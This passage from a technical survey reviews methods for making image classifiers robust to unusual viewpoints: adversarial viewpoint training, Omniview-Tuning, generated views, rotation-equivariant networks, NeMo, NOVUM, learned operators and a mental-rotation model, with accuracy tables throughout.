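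A faster search made the method practical. According to *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), an extended version of the work, *ViewFool* needed 8 hours per object on one graphics processor, while the new search needs 3 minutes. For 900 training objects, this cuts the total from 300 days to about two. The group saved more time by updating the search for only one object per category in each later pass through the data. Objects in a category tend to be hard to recognise from similar angles, so the training also uses viewpoints found for one object on others in its category.

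The table gives accuracy on hard viewpoints of the held-out objects, and on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 100 categories.

| Pictures added in training | ResNet-50, hard views | ResNet-50, photographs | ViT-B/16, hard views | ViT-B/16, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 85.6% | 29.1% | 92.9% |
| Usual views | 19.3% | 85.8% | 46.5% | 92.8% |
| Random views | 33.5% | 85.8% | 67.3% | 92.8% |
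| Views found by the search | 59.6% | 85.7% | 83.1% | 92.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by at most 0.3 points, probably because the training mixed in 32 ordinary photographs for every hard view. On held-out objects, accuracy rose by more than 50 points for both networks. Part of that gain did not come from unusual views, since adding renderings of the usual ones raised accuracy by 10 and 17 points, presumably by getting the networks used to the look of rendered images. Random views added a good deal more on top of that, and the search added another 26 points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16.

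The group made the source pictures from viewpoints on the upper half of the sphere around each object, so none shows an underside. Training on them might still help with some overturned buses, because a bus lying with its roof towards the camera looks much like an upright bus seen from above, apart from the road. But the training set has nothing that looks like a bus lying with its underside towards the camera.

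The extended version also calculates how far the viewpoint can move before a smoothed classifier's answer could change. A smoothed classifier averages the network's answers over many random viewpoints near the original. If one label leads by a large enough margin, it is guaranteed to remain the top label within a certain radius, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the estimate is wrong. Adversarial training raised the average radius for ResNet-50 from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 allows a change of at most 18 degrees in the angle that spans a full circle, and 3 and 7 degrees in the other two. The guarantee requires a radiance field of the object, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that receives a single photograph.

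### Omniview-Tuning

The same group later adapted vision-language models in *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Retraining even ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects took about 400 hours of processor time, so repeating the full search for such large models would have taken too long. Instead, the group prepared all the views in advance.

Their dataset has 4.6 million captioned pictures, covering about 94,600 objects in 1,600 categories. Just over half are renderings of 24,495 3D models, each from 100 random viewpoints, again in the upper hemisphere. The rest are frames from videos of real objects. Another vision-language model, InstructBLIP, wrote the captions. It had the same weakness the researchers wanted to fix, and called a couch a bed when shown it from some angles, so they included the correct category in each prompt.

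Apart from a constant margin, the training minimises

L_match + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ d(zᵢⱼ, cᵢ)

L_match is CLIP's usual loss for matching pictures to captions. In the second term, zᵢⱼ is the model's list of numbers for view j of object i, and cᵢ is a weighted average of these lists over all views of that object. The distance d is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The sum covers only the five views farthest from the average, to change the original model as little as possible. Choosing these views replaces the inner search of the earlier method, and pulling them towards the average is the outer step.

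For the same reason, the group froze most of the weights. In the largest version of OpenCLIP, they trained 11.8 million of the 428 million weights.

Average accuracy on four sets of unusual viewpoints rose by 8.9 to 10.2 points for three sizes of OpenCLIP. In the largest version, training on the new pictures and captions alone raised the average from 53.4 to 56.0 per cent, adding a small module raised it to 57.5, and adding the distance term raised it to 62.3. More views are therefore much more useful when the training explicitly links views of the same object. Picking the farthest views mattered less, since picking views at random lowered the smallest version's average by only about a point.

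Ruan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy elsewhere as minimal, but some of the losses within their averages are large. The smallest OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 50.3 per cent on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects, and from 75.8 to 65.0 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs. A gain of 8 points on another collection partly offset these losses in the average. The largest OpenCLIP lost less, 3.2 points on ImageNet-R and 4.5 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on ImageNet itself mostly rose by a point or two, but this is a weak check for forgetting because the group included ImageNet's training photographs in the tuning.

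### Generated views

Newer methods use image generators to create views without a 3D model of each object, or to make renderings look like photographs. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used single photographs to generate 3D changes that misled vision-language models, and reproduced some of these changes with real objects. They used the resulting pictures to test models, but a similar search could supply hard views for training.

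*Ultimate3D* (He, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines a renderer with a generator. The renderer produces a depth map and an outline of a 3D model from a chosen direction. The generator then creates a realistic object and background that match them, so the geometry is exact and only the appearance is invented. The dataset has about 85,000 pictures, from 1,180 3D models each shown in 72 combinations of orientation, camera height and distance, including views from below. Open models tuned on these pictures beat commercial models by an average of 29.7 points.

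However, the questions were about which way an object faces, whether the camera is above or below it, and how close it is, so the gain is in reporting pose. He and colleagues also kept every object upright, so a model could learn to recognise a view from below without seeing a bus on its side.

Robotics provides some evidence on whether generated views are good enough to learn from. *InfiNoVA* (2026) tested robot arms on four tasks, such as stacking and sorting. Moving the camera cut the average success rate from about 65 per cent to 7.5. Training on views from an earlier generator, VISTA, left it at 7.5 per cent, while views from the new generator recovered about 57 per cent of the loss, bringing it to roughly 40 per cent. *ARGUS* (2026) notes that generated views can contain visible errors and that researchers have often tested them only on small changes of viewpoint. It also notes that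 they often work poorly for large changes, which would include an overturned bus.

Multi-view training can also work without a generator. In *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025), it raised success rates by 8 to 15 per cent for simulated robots following written directions when the camera's height and angle varied. These robots have to act correctly from a new viewpoint, which is a different task from naming an object in an unusual pose.

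### New objects, new classes and real photographs

A method that helps only with the 3D models used in training is of little use, because classifiers are mostly used on other objects. The clearest evidence of a gain on new objects is the 2023 study's test on 100 held-out models. It suggests that Alcorn and colleagues were right to want more objects, although the two studies also differ in their networks, pictures and choice of viewpoints.

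The evidence from ImageNet-V+, the group's larger benchmark, is weaker. The benchmark consists of 100,000 renderings from hard viewpoints, and the extended 2023 paper states that they show the same 1,000 object models that the group had built for training. A ViT-B/16 rose from 11.8 to 75.5 per cent on it after adversarial training, but most of the objects were probably in its training data. Omniview-Tuning's data also drew on that collection, so its gains on ImageNet-V+ have the same problem.

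None of these experiments tests new classes, because the held-out objects of 2018 and 2023 all belonged to classes that had other objects in the training set. A proper test would leave buses out of the multi-view data, train on many other objects seen from every side, and then show the network an overturned bus. Small experiments of this kind, such as those by Perin and Deny, found limited transfer. For a fixed list of labels, researchers could avoid the problem by collecting 3D models for every class, and Omniview-Tuning already has about 15 per category. This is harder for a chat model, which has no fixed list.

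The next table compares the gains on renderings with those on photographs, in percentage points.

| Test pictures | Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | Omniview-Tuning, largest OpenCLIP | Omniview-Tuning, largest Meta-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ (renderings) | +15.5 | +16.6 | +9.0 |
| ImageNet-V (renderings) | +10.8 | +6.5 | +2.0 |
| MIRO (photographs) | +8.5 | +7.7 | −1.7 |
| OOD-CV, unseen poses (photographs) | – | +4.9 | −1.9 |
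| ObjectNet (photographs) | +1.5 | – | – |
| CO3D (photographs) | +1.4 | – | – |

The gains are generally smaller on photographs, and the largest Meta-CLIP, which started out the most accurate of the three, lost accuracy on them. Adversarial training helped most on MIRO, whose photographs show each object from all around. Training on random views raised accuracy there by only 1.4 points, so searching for hard views helped substantially. The 1.5-point gain on ObjectNet may have little to do with viewpoint, because accuracy on the depictions in ImageNet-R rose by the same amount.

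Small gains are expected on photographs that show mostly ordinary views, such as those in CO3D. But the improvement on photographs also shrank when Ruan and colleagues put a tuned version of CLIP into the chat model LLaVA. By their measure, the share of captions that named the right object rose by 8 to 9 points on ImageNet-V+, but by only about 0.4 to 1.1 points on OOD-CV's photographs of unseen poses.

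## Networks with rotation built in or learned

Training on more views teaches a network how particular kinds of object look when turned. Another approach is to change the network itself so that what it learns about an object in one orientation carries over to others. According to Perin and Deny's theory, building in rotation invariance would remove the errors on rotations missing from the training data.

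### Filters in four orientations

An ordinary convolutional network has to learn separate filters for vertical and horizontal edges. Cohen and Welling introduced the group-equivariant network, which learns one filter and applies it in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations that includes all their combinations and a way to undo each of them.

The edge filter with rows (−1, 0, 1) outputs 3 on a matching edge and 0 when the edge is rotated by 90 degrees. The table also includes the filter's three rotated copies. All rotations are anticlockwise.

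| Filter turned by | Response to the original edge | Response to the edge turned by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 3 |
| 180° | −3 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −3 |

Turning the edge moves each response down one row without changing its value, so the four responses together are equivariant. Their maximum is 3 in both columns, so pooling over orientation by taking the maximum gives an invariant answer.

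Each copy of the filter produces a map of its responses across the whole picture, and the network keeps all four maps. A filter in the next layer therefore has four grids of weights, one per map. To turn this filter by 90 degrees, the network turns each grid and moves it to the next map. A filter that responds to a bus's row of windows above its row of wheels then has a copy that responds to the same arrangement on its side, without any training on turned buses.

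Cohen and Welling expected pooling over orientation in early layers to reduce accuracy, since later layers would receive the positions of edges but not their directions. They trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits turned by random angles and tested them on 50,000 others. An ordinary network mislabelled 5.03 per cent of the test digits. A network that pooled over orientation after every layer mislabelled 3.21 per cent, and one that pooled only after the last layer mislabelled 2.28 per cent. The built-in guarantee covers only multiples of 90 degrees, so the networks still had to learn the angles in between from their training pictures.

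The design also helps with upright objects. On CIFAR-10, a version that includes mirror images reduced a ResNet's error from 9.45 to 6.46 per cent, or from 5.61 to 4.94 per cent when training included flipped and shifted copies. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce these figures but found a similar advantage, with error falling from 13.10 to 8.06 per cent without the extra copies. This is probably because edges and textures run in many directions even when the object is upright. These results don't measure robustness to rotation, because the test photographs were not turned.

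### The cost, and what invariance discards

Applying each filter in four orientations takes about four times the computation of an ordinary network with the same number of weights. The ordinary network for the digits had 20 filters per layer, so a typical layer applied 20 × 20 = 400 small grids of weights. The equivariant network had 10 filters and 40 maps per layer. A typical layer learned 10 × 40 = 400 grids and applied each in four orientations, for a total of 1,600. The overhead that Cohen and Welling call negligible is only the computation needed to turn the filters, compared with an ordinary network that has the same number of maps.

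Rotating the filters in steps of 10 degrees would take 36 times the computation, because a full turn contains 36 such steps. Steps finer than a quarter turn would also be inexact, because they generally require blending neighboring values in the filter, as rotating a photograph does.

The guarantee applies when the whole picture turns. A photograph of a bus lying on its side on an upright road is not a turned copy of an ordinary photograph, so any filter large enough to cover both the bus and the road receives a combination it was not trained on.

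Full invariance discards orientation, which a network needs to tell a 6 from a 9. An equivariant network keeps this information until it pools, so a second output could predict the orientation from the unpooled maps. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies the four-orientation design to tissue images. The network's last layer can produce either an invariant label for the whole image or a map that rotates with the image.

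### Why rotation in depth is different

Group convolution needs a fixed rule for how a transformation moves the pixels. Rotation in depth has no such rule, partly because it reveals hidden surfaces. For example, two buses that differ only in roof colour look the same when viewed directly from the side, but different once they roll so that their roofs face the camera.

Surfaces that stay in view cause a problem too, because their movement depends on depth. When an object turns by an angle θ about a vertical axis, far from the camera, a point's horizontal position changes from x to

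x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ

where z is its depth relative to the axis. Two points with x = 1 but depths of 0 and 1 look equally far to the side. After a turn of 30 degrees, they are at 0.87 and 1.37. The original picture does not contain z, so a network has to get the shape from somewhere else. It can store a 3D model, or it can learn from its training pictures what shapes and hidden surfaces to expect.

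### Classifiers that store a 3D shape

Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), in *NeMo*, store a mesh for each category of object and attach a list of numbers, or features, to each of its corners. To find the pose of a car, the program places the mesh in a trial pose and compares its features with those that a ResNet-50 computes from the photograph. Leaving out the terms for the background and hidden parts, it looks for the pose m that minimises

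Σᵢ ‖fᵢ − θᵢ(m)‖²

where fᵢ is the list of features at position i in the picture, and θᵢ(m) is the list belonging to the part of the mesh that pose m puts there. Training makes the features similar for the same part of different cars, whatever their colour, and different for different parts, such as the front and back tyres.

The program tries 144 poses, then improves the best one by gradient descent. Comparing features rather than pixels gives a smoother loss, which Wang and colleagues describe as generally having one clear minimum. The starting pose still matters. On photographs of 12 kinds of object, the program came within 30 degrees of the true orientation 86.7 per cent of the time with 144 trial poses, 80.4 per cent with six and 54.9 per cent with one.

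To test unseen views, the team trained on front and rear views of cars and tested on side views. StarMap, in the table, is an earlier method that locates key points on an object.

| Method | Familiar views, error under 30° | Side views, error under 30° | Side views, error under 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 55.3% | 11.5% |
| StarMap | 98.2% | 77.6% | 34.2% |
| NeMo | 96.8% | 97.0% | 85.4% |

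Cars are a favourable case, since accuracy was about as high from unseen directions as from familiar ones for only some categories. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on ten kinds of object, unseen poses lowered NeMo's accuracy from 66.7 to 56.9 per cent and a ResNet-50's from 62.4 to 45.2 per cent. NeMo also takes about 8 seconds per picture, and it does not recognise objects by itself because it must be given their category, position and size.

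Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, turned the idea into a classifier. Each category has a box covered with about 1,100 Gaussians, which are soft blobs in 3D space, and each Gaussian has its own list of features. The score of category y is

S_y = Σᵢ max{ maxₖ fᵢ·Cₖ, maxₙ fᵢ·βₙ }

where the Cₖ are the features of that category's Gaussians and the βₙ are examples of background features. The product fᵢ·Cₖ is 1 when two lists match perfectly. If the best match for a wheel is 0.9 among the bus's Gaussians, 0.4 among the chair's and 0.3 in the background, the wheel adds 0.9 to the bus's score and 0.4 to the chair's. The category with the highest total wins.

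The formula doesn't use the positions of the matching Gaussians on the box, so the classifier is nearly as fast as an ordinary network, and a bus can score well in any pose as long as its parts are recognisable. The 3D box still matters in training. Replacing it with a single list of features per category lowered accuracy by up to 15 points on pictures where something else hid part of the object.

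On photographs of unseen poses from OOD-CV, NOVUM labelled 88.1 per cent correctly, compared with 61.2 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 71.4 per cent for a Swin transformer. The advantage over ResNet-50 may be smaller than this, because Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that scored 76.1 per cent on the unseen poses in their enlarged benchmark. They cropped the photographs to the object and trained the network differently, so the two ResNet-50 results are not directly comparable.

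NOVUM can also estimate pose by matching its box to the picture, as NeMo does. On the same unseen poses, its estimate was within 30 degrees of the true pose only 24.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent for ResNet-50. NOVUM therefore doesn't label objects well because it works out how they have turned.

Neither system needs accurate 3D shapes. In NeMo, a plain box for each category worked about as well as a detailed mesh. But both need the object's pose in every training photograph, which is slow to annotate. For OOD-CV, an annotator chose a similar 3D model and marked points to align it with the photograph, and at least two others checked the result. This took about 15 minutes per photograph, or roughly 2,000 hours for 7,983 photographs. At that rate, the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet would take 320,000 hours.

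A stored shape also does not supply the appearance of surfaces missing from the training photographs. NOVUM's training loss includes only the Gaussians visible in each photograph. If every bus in the training set stands on its wheels, the Gaussians on the underside of the box are never trained.

### Learning a rotation from examples

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained a network on a few rotations and had it extend them to larger ones. They coloured MNIST digits blue, placed them on random black-and-white checkerboards, and rotated them in steps of 36 degrees. They left out the 9s to avoid confusion with 6s.

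The network first multiplies the picture's 2,352 numbers by a matrix of learned weights to get a list of 70. It then applies an operator, φ, to this list instead of rotating the picture. In the simpler version, φ divides the list into seven blocks of ten and moves each number one place along within its block, with the last number returning to the front. Applying φ ten times restores the original list, just as ten turns of 36 degrees make a full circle.

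In training, the network receives two copies of a digit, turned by k₁ and k₂ steps. It applies φ backwards k₁ times to the first list and k₂ times to the second, which gives Z₁ and Z₂. The loss is

L = L_label + ‖Z₁ − Z₂‖²

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second is small when undoing the two rotations gives the same list. In another version, the network also learns φ, starting from a random matrix. An extra loss term encourages φ to return every list to its starting point after 70 applications, so the researchers do not have to specify that a full circle takes ten steps.

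The training pictures included only rotations of up to 72 degrees either way. A rotation of 144 degrees is four steps of 36, so the network can undo it by applying φ backwards four times, if the operator still works that far outside the training range. The network does not receive the angle at test time, so it tries all ten possible rotations and picks the one whose result is closest to any of 2,000 stored examples.

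| Network | Angles in training | Unseen angles |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 74–79% | 25–32% |
| Fixed operator, angle unknown | 87% | 86–87% |
| Learned operator, angle unknown | 85–89% | 86–87% |
| Learned operator, angle given | 96% | 95–96% |

The operator therefore removed nearly all of the accuracy drop at unseen angles. Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong angle, since accuracy was about 9 points higher when the network received the right one. With 2,000 stored examples, the search found the right angle only 71.5 per cent of the time. Many digits assigned a wrong angle still got the right label, perhaps because some, such as 0, look much the same after a turn.

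The network without an operator is a weak comparison, with only 77 per cent accuracy on upright digits. It also did not use the number of steps each training picture had been turned, which the other networks needed. The learned version therefore requires training pictures with known relative angles, though it requires no formula for rotation.

Dinh and Deny also trained a network on digits shifted either horizontally or vertically, then tested it on digits shifted both ways at once. Accuracy stayed high for most combinations. With 14 possible shifts in each direction, training on one direction at a time requires 28 kinds of example instead of the 196 needed to cover every combination.

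Nobody has yet shown that such operators work on large, complex datasets outside the range of the training data. Dinh and Deny name three obstacles:

- No theory says how far beyond the training range an operator remains equivariant.
- It is unclear which layer the operator should act on. One layer is enough for shifts and in-plane rotations, but rotation in depth may need many layers before the operator can work.
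- The best mathematical form for the operator is also unknown.

### A model of mental rotation

An operator can act on a 3D representation instead of a list. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, December 2025) uses this approach to imitate how people compare Shepard and Metzler's block shapes.

Nineteen people took part in the first experiments, which were run in virtual reality. Four were later excluded for atypical behaviour. Each person had to decide whether two shapes, turned by 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees relative to each other, were the same or mirror images. In one version, people could turn one of the shapes with a thumbstick. The shape vanished while it turned, so they could not watch for the moment when the two matched.

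People used the thumbstick only 1.05 times per trial on average, and usually stopped within 45 degrees of a match. Response times varied widely even at the same angle. The team concluded that people can make large jumps instead of always rotating an image steadily, and that they compare rough descriptions that stay the same within a 90-degree range.

The model has three parts, each trained separately:

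1. An encoder converts a picture into a three-dimensional grid of features. Its training uses pairs of pictures of the same shape. It turns the grid from one picture to the orientation of the other, then has to reproduce the second picture.
2. A transformer converts the grid into a list of nine directions, such as "up" or "left", that lead from one cube to the next.
3. A small network compares two such lists. It answers "same" or "mirror image", or asks for a turn of 90 degrees either way or 180 degrees. After a turn of the grid, the second and third parts run again.

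The model was right 96.1 per cent of the time on shapes that were not in its training data. People were right 91.1 per cent of the time without the thumbstick and 95.3 per cent with it. Pairs of ordinary networks, trained directly on the task, did no better than chance on new shapes except when the rotation was in-plane.

The model made no turns when the two shapes had the same orientation, and averaged 0.71 turns at 60 degrees and 1.03 at both 120 and 180 degrees. If every turn takes the same time, this explains why people slow down between 0 and 120 degrees. It doesn't explain why people without the thumbstick took longer at 180 degrees than at 120. The model also didn't reproduce how much people's number of turns varied, and its errors were not consistent with theirs.

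With its third part trained to answer only "same" or "mirror image", the model was right 97.0 per cent of the time without turning the grid. Turns helped only when this part had a single layer, raising accuracy from 86.2 to 96.1 per cent. The model's success on new shapes therefore depends mainly on the 3D grid and the descriptions made from it.

The model does not work on shapes outside this family of blocks. Its encoder probably learned to fill in hidden cubes by training on many similar shapes, which would not help it predict what the underside of a bus looks like. The model also compares shapes instead of naming them, and experiments on people suggest that naming may not involve mental rotation.

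### How the approaches compare

The table lists what each approach needs in advance, the rotations it covers and the most realistic of the tests described above.

| Approach | Needed in advance | Rotations covered | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in four orientations | The set of rotations | In-plane, exact only for quarter turns | Small upright photographs; tissue images |
| NeMo | Category, a mesh or box, and the pose in each training photograph | In-plane and in depth | Estimating the pose of objects in photographs |
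| NOVUM | A box per category and the pose in each training photograph | In-plane and in depth | Naming ten kinds of object in unseen poses |
| Learned operator | Relative angles of the training pictures | In-plane, including unseen angles | Digits on checkerboards |
| Mental-rotation model | Relative angles and descriptions of the training shapes | In depth, about a vertical axis | Rendered block shapes |

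NOVUM has the strongest result on photographs of unseen poses, but it needs the most labor-intensive annotation. The learned operator needs much less information and extends rotations well beyond its training range, though only for digits. With NOVUM's approach, a chat model would need a separate 3D box for every kind of object, which is impractical. A method that learns rotation from examples would be easier to adapt if it worked on photographs.

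All of these designs still need training pictures that show surfaces such as the underside of a bus. Built-in rotation could reduce the number needed, because one view of an underside would also cover its in-plane rotations.
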